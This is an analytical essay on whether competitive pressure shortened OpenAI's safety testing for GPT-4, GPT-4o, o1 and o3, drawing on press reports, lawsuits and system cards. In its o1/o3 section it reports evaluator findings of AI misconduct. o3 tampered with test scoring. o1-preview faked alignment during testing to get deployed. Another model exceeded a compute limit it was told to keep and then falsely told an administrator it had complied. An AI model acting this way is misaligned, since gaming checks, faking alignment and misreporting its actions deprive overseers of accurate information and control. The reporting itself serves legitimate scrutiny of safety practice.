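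OpenAI's staff did not expect much from ChatGPT. In a bet on how many people would use it in its first week, the highest guess was 100,000, and it passed a million users in five days. According to Willison (2025), OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told *Forbes* that nobody at the company had found it especially useful. Chief executive Sam Altman introduced it as an "early demo". In the race models, a developer takes risks because it thinks winning matters a great deal, but OpenAI seems to have hurried this release partly because it thought little was at stake.

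After ChatGPT launched, Google reportedly declared a "code red" over the danger to its search business, according to The Economist. Business Standard, citing a *Wall Street Journal* story, reported that Microsoft had a few weeks' notice of the launch and that some of its employees worried ChatGPT would draw attention away from the new version of its Bing search engine, to which they were adding OpenAI's models.

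### The test in India

Microsoft launched the new Bing, which ran on GPT-4, in February 2023, about a month before OpenAI released GPT-4 itself. Bing's chatbot, which sometimes called itself Sydney, soon became known for hostile and disturbing replies. According to a *Wall Street Journal* report carried by Lokmat Times, Microsoft went ahead after OpenAI warned it against launching too early on an unreleased version of GPT-4 and said that reducing the strange and inaccurate answers might take time.

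Microsoft disputes a claim that it was already using GPT-4 in India in 2022. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI governance researcher, made the claim in a June 2024 *New York Times* article, republished by the NZ Herald. He said that some OpenAI employees believed a Bing test there contained an unreleased GPT-4, and that he had been told Microsoft lacked approval from the deployment safety board, a joint body of the two companies. He also said the board did nothing to stop the wider launch after it received reports of odd behaviour. Microsoft spokesman Frank Shaw replied that the India tests had not used OpenAI models, and that a predecessor of the board had approved the first GPT-4 release in early 2023.

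Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* gave the complaint little weight, noting that it was Kokotajlo's only specific one in the article and that Microsoft denied it. Kokotajlo's account was also second-hand. But Keach Hagey, a *Wall Street Journal* reporter, made the same claim in a 2025 book based on insiders' accounts. According to a summary of an excerpt in *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, Microsoft tested GPT-4 in India without the joint committee's approval, and Altman did not tell OpenAI's board of directors. Business Today (2025) covered the same book, so it is not independent confirmation.

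Some of the evidence does not depend on insiders. Fortune (2023) reported that an earlier version of the Bing chatbot told a user in India that he was "irrelevant and doomed", months before the February launch. This confirms that the test took place and that the chatbot behaved badly, but not which model it used. According to Semafor, Microsoft did not at first reveal that it had tested the chatbot in India. Together, the accounts make it more likely than not that the test involved an early GPT-4 and lacked the safety board's approval.

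If so, the joint safety board should have had a say. Microsoft wrote that it and OpenAI set up the board's review process in 2021 to examine powerful models before their first release or use in other products, and that they used the process for GPT-4. According to Hagey's book, Altman told OpenAI's directors in the winter of 2022 that the joint safety board had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4, but one director, Helen Toner, later learned that it had approved only one. In 2026, OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati testified that Altman had once wrongly told her that the company's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip the safety board (Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting Stuff*).

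More testing time might not have prevented the trouble with Bing. After its launch, Microsoft's technology chief, Kevin Scott, told a journalist that such problems "would be impossible to discover in the lab". Microsoft had launched Bing even though users in India had encountered these problems outside the lab months earlier.

Microsoft's part in this offers some support for the lagging hypothesis. It was far behind Google in web search, and it took a risk that OpenAI, the leader in language models, had advised against. But race position here means model capability, not market share, and Microsoft had the best model in the world. A company can evidently hurry because of its position in one market even when it has a long lead in the underlying technology.

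### Whether six months was a policy

OpenAI wrote in the GPT-4 system card that it spent six months on safety work before launch partly because it worried that competition would lower safety standards. It also asked expert forecasters how different launch plans would affect the pace of the race. They predicted that waiting another six months would slow it, as would a quieter launch than GPT-3's, but OpenAI did not wait. It added that recent launches had shown the limits of keeping quiet when anyone can easily use a new capability, as was the case with ChatGPT.

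Other facts suggest that the work schedule partly determined the length of the six-month period. Roose's story shows that by November 2022 OpenAI already planned to release GPT-4 in early 2023. It kept roughly to that plan, so nothing the testers found in the last four months seems to have caused a long delay. Much of the work also improved the product. The training that taught GPT-4 to refuse harmful requests also taught it to follow instructions and make fewer factual errors, and OpenAI would have needed some of that training before selling access to any model.

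The ChatGPT launch helped with this work. OpenAI collected answers that users had flagged as false and used them to train GPT-4 to make fewer such mistakes. It could not have had that data before December 2022, so a GPT-4 released that autumn would have been trained without it.

OpenAI had no published rule requiring six months of testing, and the later Preparedness Framework did not add one. OpenAI chose to test for that long in one case, GPT-4, when it had a long lead and a good deal of product work left.

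## GPT-4o, May 2024: one week of testing before Google I/O

On 13 May 2024 OpenAI released GPT-4o, a model that takes in text, sound, images and video and can answer in text, speech or pictures. It was the company's first big chance to apply the Preparedness Framework, which it had published five months earlier. Rivals now had models about as good as OpenAI's, which had not been the case when GPT-4 came out. Google was due to open I/O, its annual developer conference, the next day.

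### Where OpenAI stood in spring 2024

Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus had taken first place on the Epoch Capabilities Index from GPT-4 less than three months earlier. Google had announced Gemini 1.5 in February, and the Pro version could take in about eight times as much text at once as GPT-4 Turbo, the updated GPT-4 that OpenAI was then selling. In early May, visitors to Chatbot Arena rated Claude 3 Opus, Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4 Turbo within about ten points of one another, nearly a tie.

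OpenAI also had GPT-4o, which outsiders could not yet rank. After its release, it led GPT-4 Turbo on Arena by about as much as Claude 3 Opus led Claude 3 Sonnet, Anthropic's next model down. Other measures showed a smaller advance. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) describes the model as equal to GPT-4 Turbo on English text and code, better in other languages and with sound and images, and half the price for developers.

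OpenAI was therefore narrowly ahead if the model it was about to release is counted, and roughly level with two rivals if it is not. Either way, it was not clearly behind, so under the lagging hypothesis it had no reason to hurry.

### From the April plan to the launch

The fullest account of the testing is a *Washington Post* report from July 2024, which the *Sun Journal* reprinted. The *Post* spoke to three unnamed people familiar with the matter and an unnamed representative of OpenAI's preparedness team. It also spoke to Lindsey Held, a company spokeswoman.

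OpenAI's leaders had set a May launch date. In April the preparedness representative realised that testing time would be tight and raised it with them, including Mira Murati, then chief technology officer. They agreed on a "fallback plan" to launch an earlier version of GPT-4o, which the team had already tested, if the tests turned up anything alarming. So the launch date was fairly firm before the final tests began, but the choice of version was still open.

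A few weeks before the launch, the team began dry runs so it could start testing as soon as it received the model. It lined up human evaluators in several cities, which cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. It also warned the Safety Advisory Group, OpenAI's internal review panel, that there would be little time to analyse the results. Before testing began, the company invited employees to a party at one of its San Francisco offices to celebrate the product.

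The team then ran the tests in one week. Kahn, Goldman and Hays (2024) put the time at nine days in their *Fortune* article *Before Mira Murati's surprise exit from OpenAI*, citing one unnamed source. The two figures could both be right if, for example, the testers had nine days in all and spent seven of them running tests.

The same source described working days of 20 hours or more. Nine such days come to 180 hours, or about 22 ordinary working days, so each tester may have worked about as long as in the four-week period that the European Commission's guidance later described as appropriate. But long hours are a poor substitute for more days, because tired people are worse at spotting and fixing faulty tests.

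### What the single week covered

OpenAI ran its Preparedness tests for catastrophic risks on GPT-4o in a single week, but other safety testing took much longer. Outside red-teamers had access to the model from early March, about ten weeks before the launch, until late June, about six weeks after it.

The testers worked in four phases. Ten people began with an early checkpoint that handled only sound and text. Thirty then tested checkpoints with the first safeguards, and 65 tested later ones with improved safeguards. In the last phase, 65 people used the voice feature in the iPhone app, as a customer would. More than 100 people took part in all, speaking 45 languages between them. OpenAI gave no dates for the phases, so it is unclear which phase they had reached by 13 May.

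Some of the Preparedness tests also took place before that week. OpenAI wrote that it ran them throughout training and development, with a final sweep before launch. The April fallback plan supports this, because it relied on an earlier version that the team had already tested.

So comparing GPT-4's six months with GPT-4o's one week exaggerates how much testing time fell. Outside experts started testing GPT-4 about seven months before its release and GPT-4o about ten weeks before, which is still a cut of almost two-thirds. Earlier rounds also could not replace the final week, because OpenAI's rules made release depend on the rating of a model with its safeguards in place.

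### "We basically failed" and "didn't cut corners"

One of the *Post*'s three sources said of the launch, "We basically failed at the process." Held replied that the company "didn't cut corners on our safety process", though she acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for staff. The preparedness representative said that a week was enough to complete the tests and that the team had not skimped on them, but he called the timing "squeezed" and said the company was rethinking its whole approach.

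These people disagree more about how to judge the events than about what happened. According to the *Post*, many employees expected GPT-4o to pass but were dismayed that OpenAI treated its new protocol as an afterthought. The party invitations are also embarrassing because they suggest that nobody in charge expected a test result to affect the launch date. The fallback plan is a partial defence, since having a substitute version ready could have let OpenAI keep both its date and its rule against releasing a high-risk model.

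That defence works only if the results were complete and somebody had time to study them. The representative said that the team finished the tests, but Kahn and colleagues reported that the testing was "not entirely concluded or verified" when OpenAI launched the model, and that the safety team had reached only a preliminary judgement that it was safe.

A safety researcher reportedly later found that GPT-4o seemed to exceed OpenAI's threshold for persuasion, the ability to change people's views or get them to act. The researcher told colleagues that the risk might be "high" instead of "medium". Under OpenAI's framework, a "high" rating after mitigations would have blocked the release.

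OpenAI stood by the medium rating. It did not dispute that some tests after the launch gave higher ratings, but said these came from a flaw in the tests' method and did not reflect the model's actual risk.

On 8 August, 87 days after the launch, OpenAI published its risk ratings for GPT-4o. They were low for cybersecurity, for biological and similar threats, and for model autonomy, and borderline medium for persuasion. The highest category sets the overall rating, so GPT-4o was rated medium risk. In the persuasion tests, participants gave their opinions on political topics after reading articles by GPT-4o or talking to chatbots that ran on it. The tests used professional writers' articles for comparison. GPT-4o was no more persuasive than the professionals overall, but it did better in 3 of 12 cases.

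That result is far from an obvious "high", and OpenAI may well be right about the flawed tests, since persuasion is hard to measure. But the two sets of tests disagreed, so someone had to work out which was wrong, and OpenAI did so after the public already had the model. In April 2025, OpenAI stopped treating persuasion as a category for testing before release. An AI safety researcher outside the company told Fortune (2025) that such risks are difficult to evaluate before a model is in use. Oren Etzioni, a former head of the Allen Institute for AI, called the change a mistake, given how persuasive language models were becoming.

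Neither OpenAI's own rules nor the voluntary safety-testing commitments that it and other companies made to the White House in 2023 specified a number of days. Andrew Strait of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a London research body, told the *Post* that outsiders had "no meaningful assurances" that companies followed their internal policies. Under its written rules, OpenAI cut corners only if it launched before the tests were complete, and the evidence that it did comes from anonymous sources. It did so by its testers' standard if they asked for more time and did not get it. The *Post* and Kahn and colleagues both reported that staff objected to the schedule, and OpenAI has since promised more time for later launches.

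### Did Google's event fix the date?

The *Post* attributed the May date to OpenAI's leaders and did not mention Google's event. The claim about Google comes from later reporting. On 27 September 2024, the *Wall Street Journal* published an article on OpenAI's internal conflicts. According to Slashdot's *Turning OpenAI Into a Real Business Is Tearing It Apart*, the article described rushed launches and inadequate safety testing. Four days later, Kahn and colleagues wrote that Google had "largely dictated" the deadline for GPT-4o. They noted that the *Journal* had already published parts of their timeline, and said they had confirmed those parts independently with several sources.

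According to those sources, OpenAI knew Google planned to present many new AI features on 14 May and to preview a powerful model with abilities similar to GPT-4o's. OpenAI wanted to draw attention away from Google and keep people from concluding that Google was pulling ahead, so it scheduled its own presentation for the day before. Safety teams pleaded with Murati for more time. She had sometimes delayed launches at their request, over the commercial teams' objections, but this time she said the date could not change.

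Kahn and colleagues attribute the Google motive to "the sources", but they attribute the nine-day figure, the pleas to Murati and the persuasion finding to a single person. Three weeks later, Meyer (2024) repeated the nine-day figure in *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert*, but he was writing for the same magazine, so his article is not separate confirmation.

OpenAI denies the claim about Google and says that only its own safety and readiness processes determine its release dates. This is difficult to reconcile with the account of the preparedness representative, who knew by April that the date would leave too little time for comfortable testing and did not yet have the final model. Leaders could have forecast when the model would be ready, but they could not have waited for safety results before choosing the date. Google also announces the date of I/O well in advance,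 so OpenAI could plan around it. The launch one day before I/O might be a coincidence, but together with the reporting, it makes it likely that Google's event determined the day.

The claim that OpenAI brought the launch forward by months is less certain, because it comes from lawsuits. The parents of Adam Raine, who was 16 when he died by suicide in April 2025, sued OpenAI and Altman that August over their son's conversations with ChatGPT. The Los Angeles Times (2025) reported that they alleged Altman had moved up the deadline to compete with Google and so "made proper safety testing impossible". In the *First Amended Complaint*, the family's lawyers at Edelson PC also allege that OpenAI had planned to release GPT-4o later in 2024, and that Altman personally overruled safety staff who demanded more time for red-teaming.

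The Raines make these allegations "upon information and belief", a legal phrase for claims that plaintiffs believe but did not witness. They attribute the one-week figure to "reports" but cite no source for the original release date or Altman's part in the decision. In the account by Kahn and colleagues, it was Murati who turned the safety teams down. Both accounts could be true if she was passing on Altman's decision.

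Other families have made similar claims. According to IBTimes UK's *Lawsuit Claims Sam Altman Rushed GPT-4o To Market Without Proper Testing*, complaints filed in November 2025 alleged that Altman ordered the launch for the day before Google's. Tech Justice Law Project's *Kristie Alice Carrier v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) describes him as "fearing OpenAI was falling behind", while its *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) mentions only competition from other AI companies. These complaints draw heavily on the same press reports and repeat the same quotation about the launch party, so having several of them does not strengthen the evidence.

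The Raines' complaint also names as defendants up to ten unidentified investors, who allegedly pressed OpenAI to release GPT-4o sooner for financial or competitive reasons. If that pressure caused the rush, Google's conference may have determined only the launch date.

OpenAI has admitted that the week was squeezed, but the reason still depends on anonymous sources, and sworn evidence has not resolved it so far. Murati testified in May 2026 that Altman misled her about a safety review, but her testimony concerned a new model that Harrison Dupré does not name and did not address the timing of GPT-4o.

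### The features that waited

When OpenAI released GPT-4o on 13 May, users could type or upload images and get text back, but they could not yet use the spoken conversation that the company had shown on stage. Held told the *Post* that OpenAI had kept back some multimedia features at first to continue its safety work. Many users had expected the voice feature immediately, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly "squeezed" through safety testing for GPT-4 Omni*, and by July OpenAI was planning it for the autumn. The company said it also needed the time to work on infrastructure and usability.

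The safety work on voice dealt with problems that a text model does not have. In one test, the model suddenly shouted "No!" and continued in a voice like the tester's. OpenAI trained the model to use only a few approved voices and added a separate program that monitors the output and cuts it off if the voice changes. In the company's internal tests, this program caught every meaningful deviation.

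Other safeguards improved between an early version of the model and the one OpenAI deployed. When asked to identify a person from a recording, the early version correctly refused 83 percent of the time and the deployed version 98 percent. The model is also supposed to handle questions about a speaker's personal traits safely, by refusing to guess how intelligent somebody sounds and answering cautiously when asked about an accent. Its accuracy on such questions rose from 60 to 84 percent. OpenAI did not say how much of this progress came after 13 May.

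OpenAI's decision to delay voice counts in its favour, because it gave the newest part of the model the most testing time. GPT-4o's English text and coding abilities were close to those of GPT-4 Turbo, which people had been using for months, so the compressed week of testing applied mainly to the more familiar part.

But the delay in releasing speech also weakens the argument that Google left OpenAI no choice. OpenAI presented speech on 13 May and released it months later. It could have done the same with text, announcing it the day before Google's event and finishing the tests before release. Google's conference can explain why OpenAI announced the model on 13 May, but releasing it that day was a separate decision.

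### Harms outside the Preparedness tests

The lawsuits concern people who confided in ChatGPT while in distress. None of the Preparedness Framework's four categories covered such conversations, so longer testing under it would probably not have revealed the problem. The one week of testing is linked to the harm the families allege only if the early deadline also cut short other safety work.

The Raines' lawyers argue that OpenAI used the wrong kind of test, citing figures the company published with GPT-5 in August 2025. On requests for self-harm instructions, GPT-4o had a perfect score when testers sent a single message. When they sent several messages in a conversation, which is closer to how people use a chatbot, it responded correctly only 73.5 percent of the time. Edelson PC also notes that OpenAI acknowledged the same month that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations.

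The weakness was in the choice of test, so a team with more time might have designed the conversational test before the launch, or it might have spent the extra weeks testing more single messages. The lawyers also allege that the deadline forced OpenAI to cut short its work on the Model Spec, the rulebook for ChatGPT's behaviour that it published on 8 May, and that the rules on self-harm contradicted one another as a result. They cite no document or witness for that link. The April 2025 update that made GPT-4o flatter its users was a separate decision.

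### Jan Leike's resignation

Jan Leike resigned from OpenAI within days of the launch. He and Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, had led the Superalignment team, which studied how to control future AI systems smarter than people. Leike wrote on X that for years OpenAI's "safety culture and processes" had "taken a backseat to shiny products", according to the Washington Examiner's *OpenAI crunched safety testing in one week* (2024). Tech Justice Law Project quotes Altman as agreeing that OpenAI had "a lot more to do".

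Leike was writing about a period of years, and another team was responsible for the Preparedness tests. The timing still made his criticism look like a judgment on GPT-4o, and the Raines' lawyers treat it as one. He also complained that his researchers were short of computing power. Fortune's *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (2024) reported that the company never delivered the share it had promised for this research.

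The lawyers also overstate the launch's effect on other departures. They write that the launch triggered an "immediate exodus", beginning with Sutskever, who resigned the next day. The *Post* reported that he had been absent since Altman's return as chief executive in November 2023. The lawyers also cite William Saunders, a research engineer who had noticed a pattern of "rushed and not very solid" safety work done to meet shipping dates. Saunders left in February 2024, so he must have been describing earlier products.

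Saunders's account fits poorly with the neck-and-neck hypothesis, because GPT-4 still ranked first on Epoch AI's index when he resigned. If OpenAI was already rushing safety work to meet product deadlines while it had a long lead, a small gap with rivals cannot be the whole cause. The company's leaders may have believed their lead was shorter than it was, as with ChatGPT in 2022, but Saunders's phrase refers to a shipping date and does not mention a rival.

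### How far the case supports the neck-and-neck hypothesis

The GPT-4o case is better evidence against the lagging hypothesis than for the neck-and-neck one. OpenAI was level with its rivals or slightly ahead, and it still gave its testers less time than they wanted. The lawyers in the Carrier case may be right that Altman feared falling behind, but that fear fits a close race, since a company that already trails by a clear margin has no lead to protect.

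The case for the neck-and-neck hypothesis depends on motive. Kahn and colleagues' sources said OpenAI worried that the public would see Google as the leader, which is most plausible when the two companies are close. Murati reportedly refused to grant extra time, though she had done so before, which also fits the hypothesis. But nobody has said which earlier launches she delayed or how close OpenAI's rivals were then.

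OpenAI had less to lose than the leader in the race models. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, a leader limits its precautions because a rival would otherwise win the whole race. Google was going to preview an AI model, and OpenAI would have lost some publicity by launching later. Four weeks of testing from 4 May would have ended on 1 June, less than three weeks after the actual launch.

Even so, three weeks was a large part of any lead OpenAI could hope for. On 20 June, more than five weeks after GPT-4o came out, Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which beat it on many standard tests. Longer testing would have cut that lead to less than three weeks. OpenAI could not have known Anthropic's date, but it had already seen Claude 3 Opus overtake GPT-4.

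Some of the time pressure had nothing to do with rivals. The team was using a new protocol on a major model for the first time, and it had to find evaluators, rehearse and learn how long each step took. A company with no competitors might also have misjudged the schedule, although it could have moved the date with little harm. Kahn and colleagues also describe pressure to prove OpenAI's technological leadership to potential investors. That pressure grows when rivals are close, but a company that needs money may feel it even without close rivals.

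Miles Brundage, who led OpenAI's team on readiness for human-level AI until October 2024, gave a more general explanation in the departure post that Meyer quotes. He wrote that AI companies do not necessarily give safety the attention it deserves, partly because their private interests differ from society's. He also saw a further incentive to cut corners in the difficulty companies have making credible promises about safety and checking those of others. Unlike the first reason, the second depends on having competitors, so it would have mattered more in May 2024, when OpenAI had at least two close ones, than in March 2023, when it had none.

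## o1 and o3, September 2024 to April 2025: from months to days

OpenAI released o1-preview, its first reasoning model, on 12 September 2024, four months after GPT-4o. A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out a long chain of thought before answering, so that it can try different strategies and correct mistakes. Its scores depend heavily on the tools, software and computing time it gets, so testers have more set-ups to try and its abilities are harder to test quickly.

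The full o1 followed in December 2024, and o3 and the smaller o4-mini followed on 16 April 2025. OpenAI had written in May 2024 that it needed more time for safety testing before major launches, but some of its testers later said they were getting less time.

### The *Financial Times* report

Five days before o3 came out, the *Financial Times* published *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time* (2025). Its eight sources were OpenAI staff and outside testers, according to TechBriefly's *OpenAI rushes AI testing, raises safety concerns* (2025). They said they now had "just days" for evaluations that had once taken several months. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* reports that some had less than a week and quotes one current tester as saying, "This is when we should be more cautious, not less".

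The sources also complained about the quality of the tests. OpenAI had promised to check how dangerous a model could become if someone trained it further for a particular misuse, such as making a biological weapon. This kind of fine-tuning requires special data and outside experts. According to The Decoder, the newspaper reported that OpenAI had done it only with older, less capable models. OpenAI's safety report on o3-mini, a small reasoning model, gave a result for a fine-tuned GPT-4o on one biological task but none for any newer model. A former technical employee criticised OpenAI for testing checkpoints of a model and then continuing to develop it.

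The sources attribute the rush to competition. The Decoder and City AM name Google, Meta and xAI as the rivals OpenAI was trying to keep up with, while TechBriefly and Investing.com's *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025) name DeepSeek, a Chinese developer. A shortage of money is less likely to explain the thin resources testers described, because OpenAI had just announced a $40 billion funding round.

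Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, replied that the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. OpenAI said that automated tests had made the process more efficient and that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models. It also said that no agreed standard required fine-tuning tests, and that it followed best practice and published its methods. When the newsletter Obsolete asked about the story, a spokesperson referred it to the new version of the Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI published four days after the article.

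Eight sources are better evidence than the one or two behind some claims about GPT-4o, but they are anonymous, and the summaries do not match each testing window to a model or a type of test. Some external evaluators have published their own dates, which allow a partial check.

### How long external evaluators had

OpenAI's *o1 System Card* (2024) says that METR received an early version of o1-preview on 26 August 2024, o1-mini on 28 August and a later version of o1-preview on 3 September. METR finished testing on 9 September, three days before the release. It had two weeks in all, but only six days with the later version.

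METR tests a model inside an agent scaffold, a program that lets it run commands and work through a task in many steps. With a basic scaffold, o1-preview did worse than the best public models. With an adapted scaffold, in which o1-preview advised other models, the combined system roughly matched Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best public model on these tasks. Many of the remaining failures looked fixable. METR concluded that it could not confidently set an upper limit on the models' abilities in the time it had, and that a little fine-tuning or more computing time per answer would probably improve the results.

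This is the clearest published example of a short window leaving a capability test inconclusive. With more time, METR could have fixed more of the failures and seen how far the scores rose, though it might not have found any danger.

METR had even less time with GPT-4.5, a large model without reasoning training that OpenAI released in February 2025. It had an earlier checkpoint for seven days, according to miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, a list compiled with an AI model and spot-checked by a person. METR (2025) thought GPT-4.5 was unlikely to pose large risks, mainly because of what it already knew about current models. It did not believe its tests, or the results OpenAI had shared, were enough to rule out such risks.

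The *o3 and o4-mini System Card* (OpenAI, 2025) puts METR's work on the two models at 15 days, while miclchen quotes METR as writing that it took "only three weeks". The figures match if OpenAI was counting working days, in which case METR had three-quarters of the 20 business days that the European Commission's guidance later described as appropriate.

| Model | Release | Time METR had |
|---|---|---|
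| o1-preview | 12 September 2024 | 14 days, including 6 with the later version |
| o1-mini | 12 September 2024 | 12 days |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 7 days, with an earlier checkpoint |
| o3 and o4-mini | 16 April 2025 | 15 days or three weeks, with earlier checkpoints |
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | Three weeks, starting four weeks before release |

METR's testing windows were short from the start of this period and grew longer from GPT-4.5 onwards, so they did not fall from months to days. The newspaper's sources may have worked on other tests, or they may have counted from the day they received a nearly final version. METR never tested such a version of o3.

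Other dates do show a decline, though a smaller one than the *Financial Times* reported. Outside experts started work on o1-preview in early August 2024, about six weeks before its release, compared with seven months for GPT-4 and ten weeks for GPT-4o. Their work on o1-preview continued until mid-September, so some of it came after the launch. OpenAI published no such dates for o3.

### What the evaluators found

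METR estimated that o3 would succeed half the time at software tasks that take a skilled person about an hour and a half. The model did better than other public models and exceeded the trend METR had projected. It also tried to cheat in about 1 percent of attempts. In one task, to speed up a calculation on a graphics chip, it successfully tampered with the scoring in 5 of 24 runs, for example by altering the timer. METR counted runs with successful cheating as failures.

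A model that games its tests might also hide what it can do. METR saw no deliberate sandbagging in o3's answers, but sandbagging might not have been visible there, and detecting it reliably would probably require access to the model's internal reasoning. METR did not think that o3 posed significant catastrophic risks. It had tested the model in "a relatively short time" with simple scaffolds and expected that more effort would produce higher scores, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*. METR added that testing before release was not enough to manage the risks. A few more weeks would have helped it improve the scaffolds, but would not have addressed risks that arise during training or internal use.

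Apollo Research, which tests whether models deceive the people overseeing them, assessed both model families. OpenAI did not publish how long Apollo had to test them. In one test, Apollo gave o1-preview a goal and let it discover that its developers wanted something else. The model sometimes acted as the developers wished during testing so that they would deploy it, and it stated this aim in its written reasoning. Apollo concluded that o1-preview had the basic abilities needed for simple scheming. Apollo did not believe that the model could cause a catastrophe by scheming, but its tests could not definitively rule that out.

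Apollo found less scheming in o3 and o4-mini than in o1, but still found some. In one test, a model was given a limit of 100 computing credits and instructed not to change it. The model raised the limit to 500, then told an administrator that it had stayed within the original limit. Apollo thought catastrophic harm was unlikely but warned of smaller real-world harms, such as faulty code staying in use because a model concealed a mistake.

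The security company Pattern Labs gave o3 a set of hacking challenges. The model solved 16 of the 19 easy ones, 7 of the 13 medium ones and none of the 4 hard ones. Pattern Labs judged that o3 would be of limited help to a moderately skilled attacker. OpenAI also gave the UK AI Security Institute and the US AI Safety Institute early access to the model. The UK institute could test an early version of the safeguards as well as the model's abilities.

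None of these evaluators reported a danger that should have stopped the release. Most said their tests could rule out little, and METR linked this to a lack of time.

### Earlier checkpoints

OpenAI's own figures for o1-preview give reason to doubt that its checkpoints are always nearly identical to its final models. A nearly final version solved 2.5 percent of professional-level hacking challenges, and the final version solved 7.3 percent. On high-school challenges, the score rose from 26.7 to 43 percent. If OpenAI had tested only the earlier version, it would have underestimated the model's hacking ability.

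In this case the difference did not affect the safety rating. OpenAI had also tested a version without the extra safety training. That version scored about the same as the final model, and OpenAI rated the cybersecurity risk low on that basis.

The full o1 had the same problem in December 2024. US AISI and UK AISI (2024), the two government institutes, tested a pre-release version, called their findings preliminary and partial, and warned that an updated version might give different results. OpenAI's own safety report that month drew criticism for including benchmark results for a different version from the one people were using, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI ships GPT-4.1 without a safety report*.

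Testing an earlier checkpoint can also overestimate the released model's abilities, though this is less worrying for safety than underestimating them. The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that sets reasoning puzzles for AI models, found that the released o3 did significantly worse than a preview version it had tested earlier, The Decoder reported.

OpenAI tested checkpoints of o3 throughout training, then ran an automated set of tests on the versions it was about to release. It wrote that external evaluators had received both early versions and these later ones. The former employee's criticism therefore applies to METR's test of o3 but not to all of OpenAI's testing.

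### What automated tests replaced

The new Preparedness Framework contains OpenAI's fullest argument for automation. Reasoning training can make a model more capable without a large new training run, so OpenAI can release better models more often, and its tests have to keep pace. The framework provides for two kinds of test. "Scalable evaluations" are automated, with preset scores that suggest a model has reached a dangerous level. "Deep dives" include attacks by human experts, laboratory studies and tests by outside organizations.

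Every model the framework covers must undergo the automated tests. The Safety Advisory Group can ask for a deep dive if it wants more evidence, or approve a model on the automated results alone if the scores are low enough.

Automation can do a lot in a few days. OpenAI gave o3 more than 100 hacking challenges and ran each 16 times. It also built two simulated computer networks and ran up to 30 trials of each set-up to test whether the model could carry out a whole attack. A team working by hand could not have run so many trials in a week. The model solved 59 percent of the professional-level challenges, but it could not complete either network attack unless testers gave it part of the solution code.

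OpenAI's biology testing may have become less thorough as testing time shrank. Its tests of o1-preview included one that compared the model's answers with those of verified experts and another in which experts answered similar questions themselves. The four biology tests listed for o3 all consisted of questions for the model, although OpenAI compared some of the results with experts' scores. Scores on one of the four were close to the maximum, so that test could no longer distinguish well between strong models.

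On the others, o3 was near or above some of the human benchmarks. It beat the average expert score of 40 percent on virology problems. On questions about faulty laboratory procedures, only a version that did not refuse requests and had internet access beat the median expert, and no version matched the experts' consensus answers. OpenAI concluded that its models were "on the cusp" of giving novices meaningful help with known biological threats, a level of help that would put them in the high-capability category.

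Slow tests with human participants tell a developer most when its model is this close to the risk threshold. Multiple-choice scores cannot show whether a novice could use the answers in a laboratory. OpenAI can fairly defend its shorter testing by saying that automation saved time on the hacking tests, but that defence is weaker for the biology tests.

### Fine-tuned versions

OpenAI also changed its rules on fine-tuning during this period. Its 2025 framework replaced a promise to test versions trained for a particular misuse with a test of a model that rarely refuses. The framework mentions fine-tuning mainly for cases where OpenAI plans to release the weights, the files anyone would need to run and retrain the model. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, accused the company of "quietly reducing its safety commitments", though he was happy overall that it had updated the framework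 (Goldman and Kahn, 2025, *OpenAI updated its safety framework*).

OpenAI did test versions of o3 that it had trained to comply with every request. Such tests show what a model already knows, but further training on specialised data might add skills. So if the *Financial Times* was right about the missing tests, OpenAI fell short of its written rules with o1 and o3-mini. That would be stronger evidence of corner-cutting than the number of days spent testing, because anyone can compare what OpenAI promised with the results it published.

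The position is less clear for o3, the first model released under the new rules. They had appeared only a day earlier, so most of its testing must have taken place under the old ones. The change was probably not a reaction to the article, because OpenAI is unlikely to have rewritten the framework in the four days after it appeared. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, points out that the new version also dropped an explicit mention of "unknown unknowns", or risks that nobody has yet identified. Open-ended expert testing is the usual way to look for such risks, and it is hard to automate.

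### A late system card and a missing one

Early in 2025, OpenAI launched deep research, a tool that searches the web and writes long reports, but didn't publish its system card until weeks later. In the card, OpenAI warned that its models were close to helping novices create biological threats. People were therefore using the tool before they could read the warning, and outside experts could not challenge the company's reasoning before the launch.

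OpenAI released GPT-4.1 on 14 April 2025 without a system card. Spokesperson Shaokyi Amdo told TechCrunch that the model "is not a frontier model" and would not get one. That is a reasonable excuse if GPT-4.1 has no dangerous capabilities beyond those of a model already tested. The new framework covers every frontier model that OpenAI plans to release externally, as well as updates with unexpectedly large gains in capability, and the Safety Advisory Group decides unclear cases.

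Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project, a policy group, argued that GPT-4.1's improved performance made a report more important. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology told Goldman and Kahn that companies were using technical definitions of "frontier" to avoid publishing safety results for powerful new models. In 2023, OpenAI had called system cards "a key part" of its approach to accountability, but no law required them. Neither release is much evidence of how competition affected safety work, since a company might skip paperwork for a minor model whether or not a rival is close.

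The week before GPT-4.1 came out, Adler and 11 other former employees submitted a brief in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. They argued that a for-profit OpenAI might cut corners on safety. Their argument relies on the profit motive, which would be present even without a close rival.

### A safety rule that depends on rivals

In the revised framework, OpenAI also reserves the right to lower its safeguards if another frontier developer releases a system with high or critical capability without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that changing its requirements would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change, keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's, and share information to support that claim.

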